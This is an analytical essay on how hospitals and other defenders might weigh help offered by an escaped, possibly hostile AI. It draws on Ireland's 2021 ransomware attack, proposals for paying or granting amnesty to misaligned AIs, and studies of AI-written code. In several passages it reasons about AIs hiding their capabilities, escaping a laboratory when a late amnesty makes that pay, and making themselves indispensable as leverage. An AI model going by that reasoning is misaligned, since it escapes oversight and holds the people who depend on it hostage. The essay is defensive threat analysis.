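An AI that offers a filter has already chosen the form of the help. The hospital should first state its need without naming a form, for example that no intruder can reach the infusion pumps from the internet after Friday. It should then start at the top of the table and move down only for the part of the need that the rows above don't meet.

Here the hospital would first ask the AI for the list of flaws. It would send most of them to the suppliers, and it could take some of the affected systems offline until the repairs came. The Indian Express reported that some operators of government websites took them offline in 2026, when weaknesses in the web programming language PHP came to light, because they didn't think they could patch in time. The hospital would ask the AI for patches for the urgent flaws that no supplier would fix by Friday.

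That might leave a few old devices that nobody can patch. The hospital could ask the AI to write down the filter's rules, then check them itself and load them into a firewall that its own staff run. The rules would go out of date, but the hospital would still have them if the AI vanished, and another engineer could add to them. Many services can be turned into tools or information this way. The hospital gives up some quality, because written rules can't react to an attack nobody has seen before.

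If the AI refuses to give the list and insists on running the filter itself, that is some evidence that it is hostile, though perhaps not much. A hostile AI that wanted to be needed would refuse, but a harmless one might also refuse if it thought a leaked list would help criminals, or if the filter depended on judgements it couldn't write down as rules. Other proposals for dealing with untrusted AIs also favour getting information from them. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, for instance, includes known security vulnerabilities among the things people might pay a misaligned AI to reveal, though it concerns AIs still inside the company that built them.

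The less binding forms need people and time, and a hospital already under attack may have neither. If attackers will be inside within hours, 80 hours of checking would take too long, and the filter may be the least binding form that meets the need. The hospital should write down which part of the need forced that choice, so that it can move back up the table after the emergency.

### The key that Ireland's attackers gave back

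In the closest human case, a criminal gang attacked Ireland's national health service in 2021 and then gave it the means to undo the damage. In the early hours of 14 May, the gang ran Conti ransomware on the systems of the Health Service Executive (HSE). Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that nobody can open them without a key, which the attackers offer to sell. The gang wanted almost $20 million, but the Irish government said the same day that it would not pay.

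The HSE had more than 70,000 devices in about 4,000 locations. To stop the spread, it shut down its whole network, including the parts the gang had not reached. Staff went back to pen and paper, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services that morning, and radiation treatment stopped at five centres. The accounting firm PwC later reviewed the incident for the HSE's board, and its report, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), records management's estimate that the gang had encrypted 80% of the HSE's IT environment.

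On 20 May, the gang posted a link to a free decryption tool. (*Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, gives the date as 21 May.) In the accompanying message, the gang warned that "we will sell or publish a lot of private data" if the HSE did not get in touch. Vumetric's *Conti ransomware gives HSE Ireland free decryptor, still selling data* (2021) reproduces the message.

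Before the HSE ran the tool, Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre and private specialists tested whether it was safe and compatible with the HSE's systems, according to Silicon Republic's *HSE cyberattack* (2021). Officials soon concluded that it was genuine and that it worked, but The Irish Times' *HSE cyberattack* reported that they also found it "flawed" and "buggy", and some feared that it contained back doors. Officials also thought that restoring systems by hand from backups might be quicker.

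The security firm Mandiant, which the HSE had hired, then confirmed that the gang's tool worked, took it apart to see how it operated, and wrote a new one. PwC describes the new version as more stable and notes that Mandiant supported it, so the HSE could get help with it from a company under contract. The Comptroller and Auditor General adds that Mandiant obtained the part of the code that held the decryption key. Engineers then had to load the new software onto each device, with help from the Defence Forces and others.

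Another firm, Emsisoft of New Zealand, offered a similar free tool. Emsisoft took the key out of the gang's software and put it into its own package, which officials hoped might work twice as fast, according to The Irish Times. Contractors were assessing it the day after the gang posted its link.

Even with a working key, recovery took more than four months. PwC gives the progress as follows:

| Time after the attack | Servers decrypted |
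|---|---|
| One month | 47% |
| Two months | 94% |
| Three months | 100% |

By 21 September, 130 days after the attack, the HSE had restored 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. As well as decrypting data, it had to make sure every system met a set of security requirements before rejoining the network, to avoid letting the attackers back in. The HSE spent €51 million on the attack in 2021, not counting staff time or the costs of the independently run hospitals.

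The gift of the key still helped a great deal. PwC judged it highly likely that recovery without it would have taken considerably longer, contrary to what some officials had first thought. The gang had encrypted some of the online backups, and the HSE copied data to tape only periodically, so without the key much of the data would probably have been lost for good. Even with the key, the HSE reported some data as irretrievable, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General.

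### Why the key created little dependence

The HSE badly needed the decryption key, but it needed the gang only to supply it. The key would keep working because the encrypted files would not change. Once Mandiant had it, the gang could have disappeared without delaying the recovery. Engineers could also check the key easily by trying it on a copy of a damaged file. After the last server was decrypted, the HSE no longer needed the key.

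The gang kept some leverage because it still held patients' stolen data and could publish them whatever happened to the key. The Irish Times quoted a security source who thought the gang meant the key as a gesture of goodwill that would add to the pressure to pay. The government still refused to pay, and some of the data appeared on the dark web. Defenders who sort an AI's offer into one of the five kinds should also find out what else the AI holds, since it could give away a harmless list while keeping copies of a hospital's records.

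The HSE came out of the attack more dependent on Mandiant, the company that had helped it, than on the gang that had supplied the key. It kept Mandiant on to monitor its network and respond to threats until March 2022. In December 2021, PwC called that service the HSE's most crucial defence against more ransomware and found that the HSE had no long-term replacement lined up. Mandiant was a reputable firm working under contract, and nothing suggests that it exploited its position. The HSE depended on it more because the monitoring was ongoing, and if it had stopped, the HSE would have been exposed that day. PwC recommended that any new supplier's service overlap with the old one to avoid a gap in monitoring.

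The comparison with an AI fails in at least two ways. The HSE knew that the gang had caused the problem, whereas defenders might not know that an AI was behind the attacks it was helping them stop. The gang's tool was also worse than what Mandiant could write. A capable AI might supply something that no outside firm could rebuild or even understand, in which case defenders could not free themselves the way the HSE did.

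Defenders can't check most software as easily as the HSE could check a decryption key. A patch may pass every test they think of and still fail one they missed. Accepting the key also gave the gang no reason to expect more freedom, because the HSE had already shut the gang out of its network and the police were involved from the first day. Defenders who take help from an escaped AI, by contrast, may be tempted to leave it running so that it can help again.

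### How small acceptances add up

The gang made one gift, but an AI could make one every week, and each could be as easy to accept as the last. Suppose a hospital accepts one patch a week for a year, and each would take one of its engineers two weeks to replace. Each patch looks like a two-week problem on the day the hospital accepts it. By the end of the year, replacing all 52 would take 104 weeks of work. If the hospital has two engineers who can do it, they would need a year.

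Accepting several offers of help can create more dependence than the sum of each one alone if they rely on one another. A scanner that the AI wrote may only recognise flaws described in the format of the AI's weekly list, and staff may have set up their alerts around the scanner's results. Each was a small thing to accept, but if the AI stops providing the list, the scanner and the alerts stop being useful too.

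A large organisation may not know what it has accepted. The radiology department takes a tool, the pharmacy takes a patch, and nobody keeps a combined list. The HSE had this problem with ordinary software. PwC found that it had no up-to-date central register of its applications, so staff spent a significant amount of time during the crisis working out what they had, who owned it and, in some cases, what it was for, and they sometimes had to ask the vendors.

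Defenders can avoid this by keeping one register of everything they have taken from the AI. The register should record which of the five kinds each item is, when the AI last updated it, who else could maintain it and how long a replacement would take. When a new offer arrives, they ask the four questions about the whole register, including the new offer. Before accepting the first offer, they should also set a limit on total replacement time, perhaps a month for anything that patients' lives depend on. Someone needs the authority to refuse even a small, harmless-looking patch if it would take the total over the limit.

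## Deciding whether to accept help from a hostile AI

A limit on replacement time only helps defenders who have decided that they may accept something from an escaped AI. Some people who study AI risk would refuse all help from a hostile AI. Others would give something in return for it under certain conditions, or hope that people and AIs will come to need each other enough to stay at peace. Still others think the commercial AI that organisations already rely on is the more likely problem. Few of them had an escaped AI's offers in mind, so some of their arguments apply to this case better than others.

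### Refusing all help

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to attack through some channel that nobody can anticipate. The same reasoning applies to the help it would offer. Suppose a hospital's engineers estimate how much dependence each of ten kinds of help would create. Some estimates are too high and others too low, but the errors average out to zero. If the AI knows the true figures, it can choose to offer only the kinds of help whose dependence the engineers have underestimated. Every estimate they act on is then too low. The hospital can weaken this effect by asking for what it needs instead of waiting for offers, but the AI can still decline requests that don't suit it.

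The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a similar worry in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He asks how people could guard against a superintelligence whose plans they might not anticipate, or even recognise under way. They would need superhuman help. Some of it might come from people and from AIs too weak to be plotting, which he calls trusted labour, and the rest would come from AIs that might be plotting, which he calls untrusted labour. Carlsmith considers it "extremely dicey" to rely on untrusted guards. They could collude with the AI they were guarding, and catching them might again take superhuman help.

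An escaped AI is a worse case than the guards he describes, which a developer runs on its own machines. A developer can show a guard deliberately bad work to see whether the guard reports it, then repeat the test on fresh copies that remember nothing, but an escaped AI would remember every test.

But Carlsmith thinks the problem is much easier with weaker AIs. If people can recognise every harmful strategy an AI is able to use, they don't need superhuman help to catch it, and recognising a bad plan is usually easier than inventing one. Defenders can also sometimes test the help without trusting whoever supplied it. Ireland's health service tested a decryption key from the gang that had attacked it, and probably recovered much sooner than it would have under a rule against ever accepting an enemy's help.

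Defenders may not know how capable the AI is, though. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models an AI that people would halt if they knew it was highly capable. If highly capable AIs are not too common, and each loses less by hiding its ability than it expects to gain by continuing to operate, they all hide it, including the well-meaning ones. An escaped AI that seems weak enough to deal with might therefore be highly capable. The case for refusing help is strongest when defenders can't test the help itself and would have to rely on their opinion of the AI.

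### Paying an AI that its developer still holds

Redwood Research proposes paying AIs for help, but only AIs that their developer still controls and that have little chance of escaping that control. The proposal is meant for misaligned AIs, whose goals differ from those their developer intended, with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI expects a more capable successor to replace it, and the successor may not share its goals, so working with people could be its best chance of getting anything it wants.

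The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would demonstrate that it was misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and reveal how copies of it might secretly coordinate. Most of the money would stay in escrow, perhaps for years, until people had better tools to check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The delay would also give the AI a reason to want people to stay in charge, because they would pay it.

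The AI has to believe that its developer will pay. Alexa Pan of Redwood says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that developers have a particular incentive to trick AIs into revealing misalignment, so AIs will be wary. Doubt also raises the price. If an AI thinks it has a one-in-four chance of being paid, a promise of 100 is worth only 25 to it, so its developer would have to promise four times what it would pay up front. Very large promises are harder to believe, so offering more may not help.

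Nobody knows what an AI would want as payment, either. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, tried an early version of such a deal with Claude 3 Opus. They let the model object to tasks it disliked and offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. It took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid the $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour no more than letting it take its objections to Fish. The experiment is some evidence that a model will respond to a genuine offer, but little evidence about whether money would buy help from a hostile one.

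### When the AI can walk away

A developer that holds an AI can stop it, control much of what it reads and train it on documents about the deal so that it remembers what it agreed to. The developer can also save a copy of the AI to examine later. Defenders dealing with an escaped AI lose most of these advantages. The AI can take a payment and disappear, or do half the work and ask for more. It doesn't need the deal to keep running, so it can hold out for a better one. Defenders may also be talking to just one of many copies. Transformer notes that a deal with a single chat session might not bind other instances of the same model, and copies running on machines that nobody has found would be even harder to hold to a deal.

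Escape might make one part of bargaining easier, because an AI with internet access could check for itself whether a promised foundation existed and had any money. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that capable AIs would recognise genuine offers, because they would be good at finding out what was true.

The *Model Amnesty Project*, a proposal published online, concerns an AI that defenders no longer hold. To qualify, the AI must have its own code, be able to pay for its computing power legally, and have its own goals, including a stated goal of continuing to exist. It must reveal itself, obey the law and accept reasonable limits on copying and improving itself. It must also cooperate with enforcement, which could include letting the authorities control its computing power or pause it. In exchange, people promise not to switch it off or change its goals without its consent. They would still switch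 off any AI they found that had not applied.

The argument for amnesty is that a policy of deleting every escaped AI gives even a harmless one reasons to hide and to join forces with other escaped AIs. The proposal also assumes that an escaped AI would probably be weaker than the best systems in the large laboratories, because it would lack their computing power. If so, defenders would give up the right to delete a fairly weak system in return for learning that it exists.

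They would, however, be giving up the power to shut the AI down, which dependence already threatens, and relying on a pause instead. A pause of unlimited length would contain the AI as effectively as a shutdown. But it would also stop anything the AI was maintaining, so a hospital that depended on the AI too much to shut it down could not pause it either. An amnesty would be much safer if the AI were only permitted to do work whose results would remain usable during a pause, such as finished research.

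Another weakness of the limits on self-improvement is that they give the AI a motive to hide its ability if it expects tighter restrictions whenever it shows more. Mohseni describes this motive and recommends against basing a decision to halt an AI on capability alone.

### Whether concessions invite extortion

The July break-in at Hugging Face prompted an argument about amnesty in an online forum in September 2026. One participant argued that if a swarm of similar agents copied itself onto hacked data centres, people should not try to delete every copy. Finding them all would be difficult, and the agents might only be trying to score well on their tests, as they had been trained to do. He would open a channel to the agents, ask for a representative, and invite them back to the laboratory with a guarantee against deletion. The offer might also include more test tasks with full marks, or some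 computing power of their own.

Another participant objected that AIs would then have a reason to frighten the public until their developers gave them what they wanted. If people make concessions only to frightening agents with leverage, an AI will want leverage it would not otherwise have wanted, perhaps including biological weapons. The first participant accepted that this could happen with a ruthless AI but thought the gains from negotiating usually outweighed that risk. He pointed out that the agents in the July incident had avoided even mild manipulation of people. A third view was that criminals would probably release the swarm on purpose, using a model anyone could download, and that there would be little hope of negotiating with it.

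An invented example shows when the objection holds. Cooperating gives an AI inside a laboratory 10 units of whatever it values. If it escapes, it has a 5% chance of lasting freedom, worth 100, and otherwise gets nothing. Escape is worth 5 on average, so it stays. If there is also an amnesty worth 8, which AIs can claim only by coming forward promptly, an AI that has already escaped will prefer the amnesty to the 5 it expects from hiding. An AI still in the laboratory will stay, because it gets 10 by cooperating.

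But suppose an escaped AI can try for freedom first and claim the amnesty when it is about to be caught. Escape is now worth

$$0.05 \times 100 + 0.95 \times 8 = 12.6$$

which is more than 10, so the AI in the laboratory leaves. Everything turns on whether defenders will really refuse a late application. The Model Amnesty Project's threat to switch off AIs found in hiding is meant to make them come forward early. Dependence would undermine that threat. If a thousand hospitals needed the AI by the time anyone found it, the authorities would be under great pressure to grant the amnesty anyway, and an AI that foresaw this would have a reason to make itself needed before coming forward.

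Developers can reduce the problem by making cooperation inside the laboratory more attractive to the AI. Carlsmith favours this approach for comparatively weak AIs. Even with these AIs, developers would have to be careful about what they rewarded. Transformer gives the example of paying $5,000 for each piece of evidence that an AI has schemed, which could teach the AI to scheme and save the evidence.

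### Depending on each other

People and AIs might also stay at peace because each would lose too much by fighting. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law could bring this about by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. They begin with a world where AIs have no such rights. Each side can either attack the other, which for people includes switching the AI off or retraining it, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to people and the second is the payoff to the AI.

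| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| People ignore the AI | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

People and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma. If the AI ignores people, they get 5000 by attacking it and 3000 by ignoring it. If the AI attacks, they get 1000 by attacking back and nothing by ignoring it. Attacking is better either way, and the AI faces the same choice, so both attack and get 1000 each, when they could have had 3000 each if neither attacked. Only the order of these payoffs matters, not their exact values.

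Humanity and a hostile AI can't secure peace by signing a treaty, because if the AI broke its promise not to overthrow humanity, no court would be left to enforce it. But a court could enforce a small bargain, such as a vaccine in return for some computing power. Salib and Goldstein argue that a long series of these bargains would be worth far more to each side than victory, because victory would end the trade.

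Their argument depends on both sides valuing the trade. Suppose their table also included peaceful trade worth an extra 2500 to people but only 500 to the AI. If people expect the AI to be peaceful, they now prefer peace, because it gives them 5500 and attacking gives them 5000. But the AI gets 3500 from peace and 5000 from attacking, so it still attacks. For the AI to prefer peace too, the trade must be worth more than 2000 to it. Even then, a side that expected an attack would do better to attack, because it would get 1000 instead of nothing, so each side would also need some reason to trust the other.

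Accepting help from an escaped AI raises the defenders' stake in peace, but not necessarily the AI's. The AI has a stake only if it needs something from the defenders that it could not take or get elsewhere.

### What happens when the AI stops needing people

Mohseni argues that the AI will come to gain less from the trade. In his model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI doesn't care about people and gives them a share only because they make it more productive. θ is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without them, so it depends on them completely at θ = 0 and not at all at θ = 1.

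If the AI went without people and kept everything, it would produce a fraction θ of its full output. If it gave them a share x and kept their cooperation, it would produce 1 − x. It therefore prefers cooperation only when x is less than 1 − θ. People also need a certain share, $x_h$, to be as well off as they were before AI, and another, $\bar{x}$, to keep working productively. A bargain that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other is possible only if

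$$\theta < 1 - \max(\bar{x}, x_h)$$

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands. By Mohseni's formula, people then need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as before, so $x_h$ is 0.2. If $\bar{x}$ is below 0.2, such a bargain is possible until θ reaches 0.8. At θ = 0.9, the AI will give up less than a tenth of the resources, which leaves people with at most 62% of the wellbeing they had before AI. At θ = 1, it has no reason to give them anything.

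An AI that bargains hard could leave people worse off than they were before AI, even while it still needs them. It only has to give them enough to keep them working or to match what they would have if talks failed, whichever is more, and both amounts can be less than what they had before.

In the model, people also have leverage from the harm they can do to the AI if bargaining fails. At θ = 1, they can keep their old standard of living only if they can destroy a larger fraction of the AI's possible output than the share they need, which is 20% in the example. For defenders, doing harm mostly means containing the AI or shutting it down, which they are less willing to do when they depend on it.

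Mohseni explicitly assumes that AIs become more independent as they become more capable, so the mathematics does not show that they will stop needing people. He thinks dependence would end if AI could do all human work and robots could run the whole supply chain for computing, but that it might continue if new tasks for people keep appearing. The agents in the July incident ran on OpenAI's own machines and were far from independent. An AI that escaped today would still need people.

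The AI might not need these particular defenders, however. Mohseni also finds that if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another, so each gets no more than it would have had without a deal, no matter how badly the AI needs the supply. An escaped AI that can rent servers from a hundred companies depends heavily on people as a whole but hardly at all on the company that wants to switch it off. Mutual dependence therefore protects defenders only if the suppliers act together, and that protection could fail long before AI can do without people.

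The model also assumes that whatever people keep is a loss to the AI. An AI with modest goals might be able to get everything it wants without taking anything from people, and Mohseni accepts that they would then lose nothing if bargaining failed. Defenders would have trouble confirming that an escaped AI's goals were that modest.

Mohseni asks whether people end up better off than they were before AI existed. That standard suits humanity better than it suits a hospital under attack, which has to decide whether accepting help will leave it better off than refusing. A bargain can benefit the hospital today and still be one of many that together leave people no better off than before AI.

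Salib and Goldstein could reply that they never claimed to cover such an AI. They limit their argument to moderately powerful systems and exclude any that could reliably overpower humanity. They also expect comparative advantage to keep people useful for a long time, because people can do work that the AI could do better but that would take it away from something more valuable. Mohseni agrees that comparative advantage would keep θ below 1, but the bargain also requires that what people add be worth more than the share they need to live on. So the two papers disagree more about how long the safe period lasts than about weak AIs.

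Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone bargains. In their model, AI systems of the same kind can all fail at once, and people then help restore them. If people mostly restore the systems that have helped them, helpful systems can spread even though helping uses up some of their resources. The effect disappears if people can't tell which systems have helped, or if the systems learn to restore themselves. It can also disappear if AIs become so numerous that human help is spread too thinly.

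Lo and Zhao also find that people may stop trying to tell helpful systems from selfish ones, because those who check bear the burden while everyone benefits. A hospital that spends weeks investigating an AI's behaviour has the same problem, since every other hospital can wait for its results. Neither paper tests its model on real AI systems, and both assume that AIs can become more independent, so their agreement is weaker support than it might seem.

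While the AI still needs people, though, defenders have something to bargain with. Mohseni advises them to track how much of the AI's labour, chips and power still comes from people, and to get binding commitments while they can still halt it. Defenders already dealing with an escaped AI should therefore not give it hardware or a power supply of its own in exchange for help, because that would raise θ and the AI would need them less in the next deal.

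### Ordinary reliance on commercial AI

Hospitals are far more likely to become dependent on an AI product they bought than on an escaped AI. The researcher Jan Kulveit and his co-authors worry about what happens when such reliance spreads through a whole society. As Mohseni summarises their argument, governments and economies have served human interests partly because they needed human work and thought, and automation removes that need. This can happen without any AI escaping or being hostile.

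In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard catastrophe from misaligned AI as speculative and put more weight on harms such as the concentration of power. They are not writing about offers from escaped AIs, but their view implies that a hospital with limited time should look first at its contracts with AI companies.

The record so far supports their view. Commercial guardrails blocked Hugging Face's responders during an emergency, and Ireland's health service had no long-term replacement for the firm monitoring its network. There is no known comparable case involving an escaped AI.

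Still, a rarer danger can deserve attention if it is much worse. A company can be sued or regulated, and it usually wants its customers to survive. A hostile AI might use the time it gained to do harm that no commercial supplier would want. But a hospital could depend on a single company as heavily as on an escaped AI, just as NASA depends heavily on SpaceX, and much of the preparation is the same. A second supplier and staff who can work without AI make the hospital safer in both cases.

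### Deciding a real case

Suppose an escaped AI offers to protect a hospital that criminals are attacking. The hospital first needs to know how long it can hold out and how soon anyone else could help. If an outside team can arrive in two days, the hospital needs protection only for those two days, and it should not let fear push it into a year-long agreement. It should also be suspicious of any deadline the AI sets, or of an emergency that only the AI seems able to explain.

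Other sources of help count only if they can do the work in time, so the hospital should call them before it answers the AI. It should ask whether they use the same AI, since a security company that depends on it is no alternative. Having another source also improves the terms the hospital can get from the AI. Redwood Research makes this point about deals inside laboratories, where the most that developers should offer an AI depends partly on whether they could make a deal with another one instead.

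The hospital then has to work out whether its engineers can check the help with tools that the AI did not supply. They can reproduce a flaw the AI reports, but if the AI provides a service, a good result would mostly show that it was behaving well at the time. An urgent attack gives the hospital a reason to want help even when its engineers can't check it, but doesn't make that help any more likely to be safe.

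Before the hospital accepts the AI's help, it needs a way to stop relying on it. That requires people who can restore the function without the AI, money to pay them, a date for ending the help and someone with the authority to end it. If the hospital leaves this until later, it will have fewer skilled staff to plan the exit and may be planning it with the AI's advice. If it has no way out, it should accept only help that will keep working without the AI.

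In the hardest case, patients will die before anyone else can help, and the AI offers only a service that the hospital cannot replace. A short, isolated use of the service might be justified if the AI is weak and already contained. But the hospital should not decide alone, because most of the risk falls on other people. If accepting would save 50 patients but add a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that kills a million people, the expected loss is 1,000 lives. Doctors may give too much weight to the 50 patients they can see, so the decision should rest with whoever is responsible for containing the AI.

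## Taking over a software fix that only the AI understands

An opaque patch is a software fix that works but that defenders don't understand well enough to change or repair. A hospital that accepts only help that keeps working without the AI can still come to depend on the AI through such a patch, because someone has to adapt the patch when the software around it changes, and possibly only the AI can do that.

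### How a correct patch stops fitting

Suppose a hospital server receives messages from infusion pumps. It copies each message into a fixed-size space in memory without checking the length, so an attacker can send an overlong message, overwrite the memory beyond that space and take control of the server. An escaped AI supplies a patch that rejects any message longer than 512 bytes. The patch stops the attack, and every pump works as before because the longest genuine message is 480 bytes.

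Two years later, the pump maker adds the patient's weight to each message, and the longest ones now take 530 bytes. The patch discards them, so nurses stop seeing some alarms. An engineer has to raise the limit, but first needs to know how many bytes the space in memory holds. A limit of 600 is safe if it holds 1,024 bytes, but reopens the security hole if it holds only 512.

One sentence from the AI explaining why it chose 512 would have answered the question. In a short patch, an engineer can still work out the reason by reading the code. But if the AI had replaced the server's whole message-handling module, the number might matter in a dozen places, and the engineer might be afraid to change it. The hospital could then either refuse the pump maker's update, which may contain security fixes, or ask the AI for help again.

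Programmers often leave behind code that only they understand without any bad intent, because they were in a hurry or carried the reasons in their heads. "Programming as Theory Building" (1985), by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur, describes a case in which one group wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, and a second group set out to extend it. The second group had the full source code, extensive design notes and advice from the first group, but several of its proposed changes would still have wrecked the compiler's structure. The first group saw this at once and suggested simple changes that fitted. Naur concluded that the important knowledge was a theory of the program in its programmers' minds, which documents could not fully convey. Notes from an AI would help a hospital, but on Naur's account they would not be enough.

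### Forty lines or six thousand

A patch can be hard to understand simply because it is long. Suppose a hospital engineer can carefully read 200 lines of unfamiliar code an hour, for four hours a day. The AI could fix the pump server with a 40-line patch or a 6,000-line replacement for the module. The engineer must also read the existing code that the fix touches, say 360 lines for the patch and 1,000 for the replacement.

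| | 40-line patch | 6,000-line module |
|---|---|---|
| Lines to read, including existing code | 400 | 7,000 |
| Reading time | 2 hours | 35 hours |
| Working days | Half a day | Nearly 9 |

In a month of 20 working days, the engineer could read 40 such patches but only two such modules. The module also becomes harder to keep up with if the AI keeps improving it. Reading the changes takes the engineer three hours a week if the AI rewrites a tenth of the module weekly, but 30 hours if it rewrites all of it, and the engineer has only 20 available.

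The reading speed is an assumption, and an engineer who read at half that speed would need 4 hours and 70 hours. The estimate for the module is probably too low anyway, because parts of a long program affect one another and the engineer has to keep rereading earlier sections. Reading is also only the first step, since an engineer can understand what every line does and still not know which lines are safe to change.

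A large replacement is sometimes the better repair, for example when the old module has the same mistake in fifty places and fixing one of them would achieve little. But the hospital should count the extra 33 hours against the replacement, and ask for the small patch unless the AI can show why the patch would be inadequate.

### How closely people read what AI writes

Companies that use ordinary AI coding tools already have this reading problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it joins the main version. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by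 which time the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

The company reached its target after ten months. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
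| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

Nearly all of the lost human review was therefore review that included written comments. A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may have understood it fully, but no one can tell from the records.

He and colleagues looked for damage and found none. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes. After an AI-authored change, its author was not significantly more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature (the differences were 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points over one and two weeks). The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they say their measures would miss slower problems, such as code becoming harder to maintain. An opaque patch by definition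 works when it arrives, so these slower problems are the ones that matter.

Volume seems to matter more than the AI label. When the researchers compared changes by the same author in the same month, AI-authored ones were just as likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments after the target was set. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a broader study, covered between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Those with traces of AI got human review less often than the rest, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, including those with no sign of AI.

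Open-source projects may read even less. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. Changes from people with little standing in a project were merged faster and with less scrutiny than those from its core members.

A hospital's engineers would presumably try to read an escaped AI's patches more carefully than these developers read their colleagues' work, and they might manage it for the first patch. By the fiftieth, if every earlier patch had been sound, they would be under the same pressure as the company's reviewers.

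### Whether other people can change it

Review records are indirect evidence. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested maintainability directly with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned these solutions to new participants, who developed them further without AI. The researchers had published their questions and design in advance, in *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024), so they could not pick a favourable measure afterwards.

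The second group took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the first developer had used AI. Neither difference was statistically significant, and further analysis suggested that any benefit to the second group from the earlier use of AI was small and very uncertain. The AI users in the first phase had finished their task faster, with a median time saving of 30.7%.

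This is the best evidence against assuming that AI-written code is opaque, but it doesn't transfer easily to an escaped AI's patch. Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, before coding agents that complete whole tasks on their own became common. A person wrote each solution with an AI assistant's help and presumably understood it. The application was also small enough for a newcomer to learn during the experiment. An escaped AI would write the patch alone, probably for an old system that few people understand, and no person would ever have held a theory of the patch in Naur's sense.

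### Eleven days to rewrite Bun

A recent project comes closer to the harder case. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, has worked at Anthropic since the company bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to move Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors.

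The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner first spent about three hours working out with the model how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, and tried the method on three files. Then about 64 copies of the model worked at once. One copy wrote each piece, and two others saw only the resulting change and looked for reasons it was wrong. Sumner watched the process and corrected the instructions when it went wrong. He merged the result after 11 days, once it passed all of Bun's existing tests. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At list prices, the model's work would have cost about $165,000.

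At its peak, the model wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The hospital engineer, who reads 200 lines an hour, would need six and a half hours to read one minute's output. The whole change added just over a million lines, which would take that engineer nearly five years to read.

Sumner read much, but not all, of the new code beside the old. For the rest, he checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies. To keep the program maintainable, he had the model copy the old structure almost line for line, even where an experienced Rust programmer would have written something different. He says that anyone who understands the Zig version understands the Rust one. If so, the team can understand the new code because it already understood the old program and Sumner did not let the model redesign it. Defenders can impose the same rule on an escaped AI when it repairs their code, but not when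 it supplies something entirely new.

The tests were unusually strong, with more than 60,000 on Linux alone, and developers had written them in a third language, so they worked on both the Zig original and the Rust rewrite. The rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one, a line that checked for errors also added a file to a list. In Zig that line runs in every version of the program, but the Rust compiler removes such checks, and everything inside them, from the version that users get. The Zig and Rust lines looked almost identical, and the version that the developers ran themselves worked.

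Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why the tests should be good enough to catch mistakes in a million unreviewed lines when they had let so many bugs through in the Zig version. Kelley had fallen out with Bun's leadership and is hardly neutral, but the point is sound. The tests showed that the new program behaved like the old one in the cases they covered.

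It is less clear who maintains Bun now. In May, Sumner was hiring people with more than five years' experience in C or C++ and Rust to support it, according to OpenNET's *Утверждён перевод JavaScript-платформы Bun на язык Rust*. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, used the robobun account as a proxy for Claude's work and found that its open pull requests rose from 1,277 on 9 July to 2,475 on 27 July, and that Anthropic employees were also becoming more involved. Shortly before the first stable Rust release, Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, found that robobun had made about 15,800 recorded changes in a month and Sumner 790. Piirainen also quotes Sumner as writing that most of Bun's pull requests now "come from Claude prompting Claude".

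Both bloggers are critics, and counts of changes are weak evidence of who makes the decisions. The release did come out on 20 August, under the names of five people, and Bun (2026) reports that it fixed more than 2,900 issues. So people are still in charge, and the program works. But a successful release doesn't show whether those people could maintain the program without AI.

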